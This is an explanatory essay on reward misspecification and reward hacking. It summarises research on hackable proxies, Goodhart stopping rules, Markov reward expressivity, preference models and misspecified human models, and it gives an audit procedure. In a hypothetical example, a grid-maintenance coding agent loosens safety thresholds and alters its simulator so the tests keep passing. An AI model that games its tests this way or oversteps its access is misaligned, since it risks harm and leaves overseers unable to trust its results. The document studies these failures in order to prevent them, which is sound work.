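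Designers can also update the proxy as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it. Optimising a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to increase true value for a while, after which the designers must choose the attributes again. In the table, revenue starts seven times as sensitive as diversity, and the two are equal in the second row, where the designers should stop. The guarantee holds only if the optimiser never reduces an omitted attribute for no gain. If it might, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

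Similar trade-offs can arise in a language model's answers, where detail, warnings and readability compete because length and the reader's patience are limited. Most practical cases are less severe than the theorem's, in which the proxy ignores the omitted attributes entirely. A learned reward model often learns a feature correlated with a missing attribute, which gives some protection until optimisation breaks the correlation.

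### Why almost no incomplete proxy is completely safe

An incomplete proxy would still be safe to optimise if raising it could never lower the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy unhackable. Write J for the average total reward that a policy earns. A proxy is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

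J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable over that set. Ties are allowed, so a proxy may ignore some differences that matter.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms, even though it omits the kitchen. Small errors in the weights can also be harmless. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that gives each room one point is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen.

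This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. If the proxy omits the kitchen and every room is again worth one point, a policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

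Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change raises one and lowers the other, and that change is always possible when the policy's probabilities can be adjusted freely. Restricting the set to policies with nearly the highest possible proxy reward does not avoid the problem.

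Unhackable proxies are easier to find for finite sets of policies, because the policies cannot differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Among the robot's eight deterministic plans, the smallest possible difference in proxy reward is a whole room. Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. A particular reward model may still be hackable, but a developer who uses it only to choose among ten finished systems can have people judge all ten. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's probabilities continuously, so people cannot judge every policy it could produce.

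The definition is strict because it treats a trivial loss the same as a disaster and includes policies that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards may be better as aids to training than as specifications to optimise, though they acknowledge that the strictness weakens this conclusion. Designers cannot expect a model class that omits something important to be safe over all policies, so the practical question is how far optimisation can go before it does harm.

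### Policies as points and rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically when the harm begins. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, the one in which average reward rises fastest. The angle θ between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how far the two rewards disagree, ignoring any part of a reward that no policy can affect.

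The cleaning robot provides a small version. Suppose the kitchen is now worth two points and the other rooms one each, the proxy still omits the kitchen, and the battery lasts for only two rooms. A policy's coordinates are its probabilities of cleaning each room. Optimisation starts from a policy that cleans each room half the time and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

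1. At the start, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 2.
2. The probabilities for the attic and the bedroom rise together to 75%, while the kitchen stays at 50%. The proxy reward reaches 1.5 and the true reward 2.5. The robot now always uses its full battery, so the path has hit a face of the polytope.
3. The path turns and runs along that face. Each further gain for the attic and bedroom takes time from the kitchen. At the end, the robot always cleans the attic and the bedroom and never the kitchen. The proxy reward is 2, but the true reward has fallen back to 2.

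Inside the polytope, following the proxy raises the true reward whenever θ is less than 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face and has to turn, the true reward can start to fall, but only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face. In the example, θ is about 55 degrees and the other angle is about 35. Along a path of steepest ascent, the proxy gains less and less per unit of distance, and the risk that the true reward will fall grows.

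This leads to a stopping rule. Given an upper bound on θ, training should stop at the first step for which

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

For the robot, the vector's length is √2, so the right-hand side is about 1.15. The proxy reward rises by 1.41 per unit of distance before the path reaches the battery limit and by 0.82 afterwards. The rule therefore stops training at the limit, where the true reward is 2.5. The best policy would clean the kitchen and one other room and earn a reward of 3.

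The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The drops were worse when the agent gave more weight to future rewards, but the number of states made no clear difference. The rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

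A missing attribute sets a minimum for θ. For the robot with the valuable kitchen, θ is at least 55 degrees for any reward based only on the attic and the bedroom, however many labels the developers collect. If they assume a smaller angle, the rule may stop too late and its guarantee no longer holds.

The formula is hard to apply to a language model because every possible beginning of a text is a separate state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from samples, which may take a lot of computation and give noisy results, and estimating θ from expert judgements. Even without exact numbers, a policy that changes a lot for a small gain in proxy reward is suspect.

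### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

The theory explains why an omission matters but does not identify the omissions in a particular design. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted faulty proxies into three kinds, which make a useful checklist. They illustrate each with traffic control, where the aim is to shorten commutes and limit acceleration, which increases carbon emissions:

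- **Wrong weights:** The proxy includes the right attributes but misjudges their relative importance. An example is a proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly.
- **Wrong concepts:** The proxy measures something different from what people mean. An example is using the average speed of vehicles instead of the average commute time.
- **Wrong scope:** The proxy covers only part of the relevant area or period. If a city monitors speeds only on highways, its policy may push congestion onto local streets.

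Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies for simulations of traffic, COVID policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes on them. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the proxies, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward dropped suddenly as the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour.

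| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Wrong concepts did more damage than wrong weights in these nine hand-built cases, but that is too few to establish a general rule. When the proxy was average speed, performance on the true objective dropped suddenly as policies got larger. A small policy controlling cars on a ramp let them merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger policies stopped the cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the people stuck on the ramp had very long commutes. Extrapolating from the smaller policies would not have predicted this.

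A simple correlation test would also have missed most of the failures, because the proxy and the true reward usually remained positively correlated across a policy's own runs, even when the policy was exploiting the proxy. Testing only one kind of optimisation can be misleading. For example, an Atari proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement did no harm as policies grew larger, but with longer training the true reward rose and then fell.

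These policies were small by today's standards, and the proxies were hand-written formulas, not learned reward models. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same benchmark to find and repair errors in the proxy. They first train a policy on the faulty proxy. They then collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, and train a neural network to produce a correction that they add to the proxy.

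The training objective discourages changes to the proxy where it already agrees with the preferences. Where they disagree, the objective favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one. The process then repeats with the corrected proxy. This method needed substantially fewer preferences to produce good policies than learning a reward from scratch.

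The experiments used preferences simulated from a known true reward, which is an easier test than feedback from people. The correction also depends only on an action and the states before and after it. If none of these contains the missing attribute, the correction cannot restore it.

### How much a fixed proxy would have to specify

Developers can usually patch an omission once they notice it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent would find more omissions than anyone could patch in advance. In their hypothetical example, a coding agent maintains the software of a power grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and success in simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It also modifies the simulator so that the code keeps passing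 the tests. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

In this model, the designers fix the proxy first. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest average proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward are consequentialist, meaning they depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it. An outcome is a complete record of what happens, such as all the grid software's future logs and inputs.

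Marklund and colleagues count an average value as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The first is the value of a policy that contains no information about the environment or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and do no great harm. The second is the value when a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, which is much lower in the cases that concern them because the agent might rearrange the whole world for that goal.

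Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the true objective that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

information in bits ≥ D / p

Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Here p is the highest of these probabilities. D is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability ε, which is slightly above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. D is roughly proportional to the information needed to pick out one safe outcome. But any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, and the designers do not know in advance which ones are attainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives, roughly 1/p of them.

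With a threshold of 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A binary comparison conveys at most one bit, so supplying them through comparisons alone would take at least 4 million comparisons. That is a lot of labelling, but not impossible. Concluding that a safe proxy is unattainable requires far more extreme numbers. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the proxy might need millions or billions of alternatives.

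The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. But reward models are useful because they generalise from cases people have judged to cases they haven't. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps the coding agent, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If most groups usually contained at least one attainable outcome, the proxy would need far fewer alternatives.

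They say their results apply to any objective that current industrial training produces, but the independence assumption makes that claim too strong for learned reward models. The result is better read as a warning about fixing an objective in advance and then optimising it without limit.

A further theorem supports limited optimisation. Some proxy improves on the harmless baseline if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to uninformed behaviour, however little information about the true objective the designers can convey. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy as the agent acts.

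### Auditing a proposed class

An audit can reveal many omissions in a model class before they cause serious harm, but it cannot prove that the class is complete. The following procedure uses the power-grid agent as an example.

1. **List what matters before looking at the class.** Ask the people who will use the system, operate it or live with its effects. Include things that nobody currently complains about, since an attribute that starts at a high level has the furthest to fall. For each resource that the policy can redirect, such as time, money or attention, ask what would receive less of it if the score rose. For the grid, the list should include safety margins and the accuracy of the simulator.

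2. **Look for different behaviour that produces identical inputs.** For each attribute, try to describe two courses of action that differ in it but give the reward model exactly the same information. If such a pair exists, every function in the class must score both the same, and more labels cannot help. Better maintenance and looser safety thresholds can both halve the number of outages, so a scorer that receives only the outage count and test results cannot distinguish them. It also needs the threshold settings and a record of changes to the simulator.

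3. **Check whether the class can use the information.** Collect pairs that differ mainly in one attribute and train the reward model on increasing numbers of them. If training has converged but the model still misjudges its own training pairs much more often than careful labellers disagree about them, the class is probably too restrictive. If it fits those pairs but fails on new ones, more or better data may be enough.

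4. **Check weights, concepts and scope.** To test the weights, look for combinations that people and the reward model rank in opposite orders, especially several neglected attributes against one that the model rewards. For concepts, ask how the measured quantity could improve while the thing it stands for got worse. To test the scope, examine places and periods that the measurements do not cover, such as the years after a grid operator has postponed maintenance.

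5. **Optimise a trial version and inspect the result.** In a sandbox, train policies of several sizes for different lengths of time. Show people complete outcomes from these policies beside outcomes from the reference policy, as in the comparisons that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use. Include information that the reward model does not receive, or the judges will share its blind spots. When people prefer the outcome with the lower score, find out why and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the attribute responsible.

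6. **Decide what to do about the omissions that remain.** Where possible, stop the policy from changing the attribute, for example by denying the grid agent access to the safety thresholds and the simulator. Otherwise, limit how far the policy can move and decide in advance when to review the proxy. Repeat the audit when the policy becomes more capable or gains new actions, because either can open up trades that earlier tests did not reach.

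## Deciding how expressive the reward must be, and what that costs

When an audit finds an omission, the usual repair is a more expressive class. An invented example with three labels shows what that can cost. An assistant has ten hours to produce a report. It spends p hours on polish and the rest on research, and the true value of the report is

√(10 − p) + √p

The best choice is p = 5, which gives a value of 4.47. The developers have seen only reports with one, two and three hours of polish, with values of 4.00, 4.24 and 4.38. They fit a reward model to these three labels, and an optimiser then chooses p between 0 and 10.

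| Model class | Middle label | Chosen p | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | correct | 10 | 5.72 | 3.16 |
| Straight line | 0.1 too low | 10 | 5.68 | 3.16 |
| Quadratic | correct | 3.76 | 4.41 | 4.44 |
| Quadratic | 0.1 too low | 10 | 8.61 | 3.16 |

Even with correct labels, a straight line cannot represent a point where polish stops helping, so optimising it leads to ten hours of polish and no research. The quadratic can represent such a point, and optimising it with correct labels earns almost the full value. But an error of 0.1 in one label changes the quadratic's prediction at p = 10 by 6.3 points and makes the curve bend upwards instead of down. The same error changes the line's prediction by only 0.03.

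The number of parameters does not decide the outcome. Suppose the developers had fitted a√(10 − p) + b√p, which has two parameters, like the line. Even with the faulty label, the optimiser would choose 4.97 hours and earn 4.47, because this class is flexible only in ways that the true objective can vary. Developers rarely know the right formula, but they choose the general form of the reward, and there is substantial theory about three of these choices.

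### Rewards for single steps or whole histories

An agent that acts over many steps can receive a reward for each step or one for the whole history. A Markov reward is a step reward that depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. It gives the policy immediate feedback on each action, and the reward model only has to learn to score single steps. However, a Markov reward cannot express some simple objectives.

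Suppose an assistant writes a sign with two words, "colour" or "color" and "centre" or "center". Either spelling convention is fine, but the sign must not mix them. If the reward model adds a separate score for each word, the two consistent signs have the same total score as the two mixed ones, because each pair of signs contains all four words once. Therefore, no choice of word scores can rank both consistent signs above both mixed ones.

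Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. They proved that each of these forms includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others.

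They also give an efficient test. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. With these frequencies as weights, a policy's value is linear in the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every policy from step 2 to fall short of it by at least a margin ε.
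4. Use linear programming to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. If it is not, no Markov reward does.

The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem if rewards can take any numerical value. If rewards must come from a short fixed list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. The test also requires a finite environment that the designer knows exactly, so it can't be run on a language model's full set of possible texts. A developer can still run it on a toy version of an agent's task. The exact environment matters because a task may be expressible in each of two environments even if no single reward function works in both.

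To measure how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks, and the share they could not express grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares do not carry over to practice, because the tasks people want done are not random, but they do show that the failures are not confined to hand-picked examples. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly conclude that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks of three kinds: tasks with several objectives, tasks that require caution about risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. An example of a modal task is to remain able to undo every change.

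Scoring whole histories solves the spelling problem but makes learning harder. With ten possible actions per step, there are 10^20 histories of twenty steps, so the reward model must generalise from a far smaller share of its possible inputs. If the only score comes at the end, policy training must also determine which steps contributed to it. Often a short summary of the past is enough. The sign needs only one extra bit to record the convention used so far, and the grid needs only the agent's last direction. It makes sense to start with step rewards, add whatever summary the task needs, and score entire histories only if no short summary works.

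A language model's reward is usually computed from the full text so far, so this limit rarely affects chatbots. But a reward that scores each response separately still cannot express a preference about the policy as a whole, such as a preference for giving different users different answers to the same question. The average reward of a mixture of responses never exceeds the reward of the best response in it, so the objective needs another term, such as the KL penalty, to favour varied answers.

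### One score per response or general preferences

In the Bradley–Terry model, the preference rates for A over B and for B over C determine the rate for A over C. Suppose that people prefer A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. These are odds of 3 to 1, and the model multiplies them, so it must predict odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

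Cycles are the extreme case. Suppose one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model does best by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicted the true two-thirds would reach 0.637. The difference is approximation error. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that observed cycles in real human preference data.

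The more expressive alternative is a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that a preference model reduces to the ordinary reward model if its output must be a function of the difference between two separate scores. Preference models therefore include every Bradley–Terry model, as well as many models whose output can't be written as such a function.

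What it lacks is a quantity to maximise. In the example with three raters, every response loses to another one two-thirds of the time. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replaced maximisation with a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and each tries to write the preferred response. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against every possible opponent:

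choose π to maximise: the lowest P(π preferred to π′) over all policies π′

This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. With the three raters, each player gives each response a third of the time. Whenever every response loses to at least one other, the equilibrium has to be a mixture of responses.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than maximising a reward does. In their example, each of three groups has a preference about only one pair of answers, and together these preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. Maximising a Bradley–Terry reward gives one answer every time, even though people prefer one of the others to it 65% of the time. If the smallest group grows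 slightly larger than the other two, the reward-maximising policy switches entirely to a different answer, while the equilibrium shifts only a little.

The contrast is weaker once the usual KL penalty applies. The scores in this example differ by less than 0.1. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that is uniform over the answers, the optimised policy would produce the top answer only about twice as often as the bottom one. Scoring a single answer highest becomes a serious problem when optimisation is strong.

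The two objectives can disagree even when Bradley–Terry is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives a response that scores 1, and another gives a response that scores 5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average reward, 1.25, but people prefer the first policy's response about 55% of the time. Which policy is better depends on whether the size of an improvement matters. The game counts wins and ignores their margins, so developers who care about rare but large benefits can end up with a policy they consider worse.

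To approximate the equilibrium, the researchers have the current policy and a second policy each write a response. In their main method, the second policy is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. The reward for the current policy's response is the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer it to the other. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, one version beat a model trained with ordinary RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons on a summarisation task. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the judge was another language model, PaLM 2 Large, and win rate is what the game optimises.

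Munos and colleagues claim two further advantages for preference models. First, they say a preference model barely depends on which responses appeared in the training comparisons, whereas a reward model's scores do. This is true given unlimited data and a large enough model class. But a reward model has the same property if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and with finite data both kinds of model must extrapolate to new responses. Second, they claim that optimising preferences directly could avoid reward hacking. This is doubtful, because the preference model is also a learned proxy and the policy can exploit its errors too.

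Ranking 16 responses takes 16 scores from a reward model but 120 pairwise judgements from a preference model, and those judgements may not yield a ranking. Researchers are still looking for simpler substitutes for the simultaneous game. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* uses a game in which the players move in turn, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaces the game with a Markov chain on a graph of pairwise preferences. Before adopting a preference model, developers can check whether they need one by collecting all three pairwise comparisons for a sample of response triples. They can then measure how far the odds of A being preferred to C differ from the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C.

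### When raters disagree

A cycle in pooled labels often reflects disagreement between people, which a reward model can represent while still using scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) starts from "hidden context", information that affected the labels but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity or whether the rater was told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. Its reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number.

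Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that hidden context may be present. They can also use the distribution to optimise more cautiously. Suppose one response is worth 1 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to 70% of people and −2 to the rest. The second has the higher average, 1.5, but a rule that maximises the score at the 20th percentile would choose the first.

The distribution is hard to learn from comparisons. If raters split evenly between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer each one. A model needs evidence from other comparisons to tell these cases apart. The paper that proposed the method lists when it estimates the distribution accurately as an open question.

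*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) raises the further objection that the method averages over the hidden context separately for each response, so it does not record who holds which view. It therefore cannot distinguish a policy that disappoints the same 30% of users every time from one that disappoints a different 30% each time. If that difference matters, the reward model must take the rater or group as an input, and developers must collect enough labels from each.

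### Assuming how people choose

The Bradley–Terry model is also a theory of human behaviour. Its general version, called Boltzmann rationality, covers choices among any number of options:

probability of a choice: proportional to exp(β × reward)

A larger β means more consistent choices. Much of what researchers know about errors in this assumption comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour such as demonstrations.

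Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the assumed behaviour still lead to a correct reward when data are unlimited. If the learned reward only has to produce the right optimal policies, assuming Boltzmann rationality works for any person who takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. If the reward must also rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann assumption can be wrong only in its value of β. If people are instead assumed to always act optimally, any error in that assumption can make the learned reward wrong.

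The stricter standard is more relevant to reward models. Developers stop optimisation early or restrain it with a KL penalty, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies with each other.

None of the standard models tolerates an error in how much people discount the future, or in how the environment responds to actions. A follow-up by Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the distance between the learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that small mistakes can have large effects. Even a tiny error in the assumed discount can leave the learned reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated. Small, unstructured differences between the assumed and the actual behaviour can be just as harmful. For example, a person who barely cares about a choice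 might pick A 50.5% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference would pick it 49.5% of the time, so a slight error in the model of their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof of this last result relies on such near-zero rewards, which may be uncommon.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove a worst case, in which an arbitrarily small error in the human model produces a huge error in the reward. But their construction alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a smoothness condition, they show that

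average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of each action curves as the reward's parameters change. Intuitively, the condition says that once raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again.

The researchers tested the prediction with ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then gave the reward learner a series of human models, starting with near-perfect play and gradually becoming more like this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the human model came closer to the imitation. However, the reward had only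 one unknown, the position of the landing pad. A neural reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and its log-probabilities generally do not satisfy the condition.

Hong and colleagues bound the reward error in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because they cover different classes of reward functions. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a state and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the later penalty is worth 990 points on entry, so the two cancel and behaviour does not change. With a factor of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, and every visit yields a spurious gain of 10 points. Scaling up both amounts can make this gain arbitrarily large, however small the error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate allow such rewards, while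 Hong and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the data determine a unique reward function.

One argument for a less expressive class is that it can rule out rewards that we cannot tell apart by observing behaviour, so that a modest error in the human model does only modest harm. A class that allows any reward lacks this protection.

Another common error is to misjudge which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

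They simulated five kinds of mismatch in grid worlds, where the robot had to infer a person's reward from a path through hazardous lava. The effects varied enormously:

| Options the robot assumes | Did the person have the best option? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's | yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's, and more | yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the person's, and others | yes | −0.001 |
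| All of the person's, and more | no | 0.228 |
| Some of the person's, and others | no | 2.059 |

The loss is relative to a robot that knows the true options, so a negative value means the mistake happened to help. The median loss was zero for every kind of mismatch, and a few extreme cases produced the large mean in the last row. In those cases, the person chose the least bad of several poor paths. The robot left out the even worse paths and assumed that better ones were available, so it inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst in it.

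Pairwise comparisons have an advantage over demonstrations, edits or clicks because developers know exactly which two responses they showed. The advantage disappears if raters read only the opening of a long answer, because they are then choosing between two openings, while the reward model is trained as if they had compared the full responses.

### Learning how people choose

If fixed assumptions about how people choose are wrong, a learner can instead infer how they choose along with what they want, and the potential gain is large. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inferred reward far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that knows the horizon draws no conclusion about the distant reward,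 but one that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much better than the near one. When the learner knew which bias the person had, the bias sometimes even made the reward easier to infer.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested learning demonstrators' biases from data, using five kinds of simulated demonstrator. Learning did better overall than assuming either perfect or Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Assuming perfect behaviour did poorly when the demonstrators were noisy, and assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour did poorly when they were not. But the study found that learning biases without any prior knowledge is difficult.

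Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why inferring a reward function from behaviour requires some prior knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns it into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. Even if an observer can predict the person's behaviour perfectly, any reward function fits that behaviour if paired with a suitable planner. Without further assumptions, a policy that acts on the inferred reward may therefore incur at least half of the largest possible loss.

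Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that at least three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply outputs their behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner maximises immediate reward.
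- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and the planner minimises immediate reward.

The proof starts from any pair that fits the person. Applying its planner to its reward gives the person's behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn that behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. So none of the absurd pairs can be much longer than the simplest pair that fits, even if the simplest is the sensible one. A few more lines reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner in any pair, which yields a person who wants the opposite and systematically fails to get it.

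The paper also conjectures that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Its arguments for this are informal. A sensible pair must specify every human bias in detail, people disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple formula. A strong objection is that these arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program that generates human behaviour. People pursue goals with limited skill, so a description of their goals and limitations might be that shortest program.

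Even so, the reversed pair remains a problem, because it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible pair but recommends opposite actions to anyone who wants to help. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, contrasts this with science, where every theory has equally contrived rivals but scientists can ignore them without harm, because theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for making predictions. A strict preference for shorter programs might favour the sensible pair by a few bits, but a difference that small can depend on the programming language.

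The same ambiguity exists in ordinary reward models. If we reverse the sign of every score and assume that raters tend to choose the worse response, the predicted probabilities stay the same. Developers avoid this by assuming that raters tend to choose the better response. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish it.

A less obvious case arises when developers try to correct for a bias towards long answers by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

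P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + b × (length of A − length of B))

If r can itself depend on length, adding k points per word to r and subtracting k from b leaves every probability unchanged. No number of ordinary comparisons can then show whether people value length or are merely swayed by it, so developers have to make an assumption. They can exclude length from r, which assumes that it has no value in itself. Or they can collect some judgements under conditions they trust more, such as from experts with time to check every claim, and assume that b is zero for those.

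How much of the human model to learn therefore depends on which parts the data can determine. We can estimate from the labels how consistent each rater is relative to others who judge the same responses, so adding a separate β for each rater is fairly safe if the raters share the same objective. But we cannot tell from the labels which consistent tendencies are mistakes. A model class that leaves both the reward and the biases free will fit the labels at least as well as a restricted one, but the learned reward may depend on arbitrary details of training.

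## Deciding whether to train a separate reward model

Developers can also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best-known way is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning with a single round of supervised training. It still fits a reward function to the comparisons, but the policy class determines which reward functions it can fit.

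### The implicit reward

The derivation takes the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

1. For a reward r, the best policy is π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to one.
2. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = τ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z(x).
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The term τ log Z(x), which is expensive to compute, therefore cancels.
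4. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a loss that depends only on the probabilities of the two policies, with A again the response that the labeller chose:

loss = −log σ(τ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − τ log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

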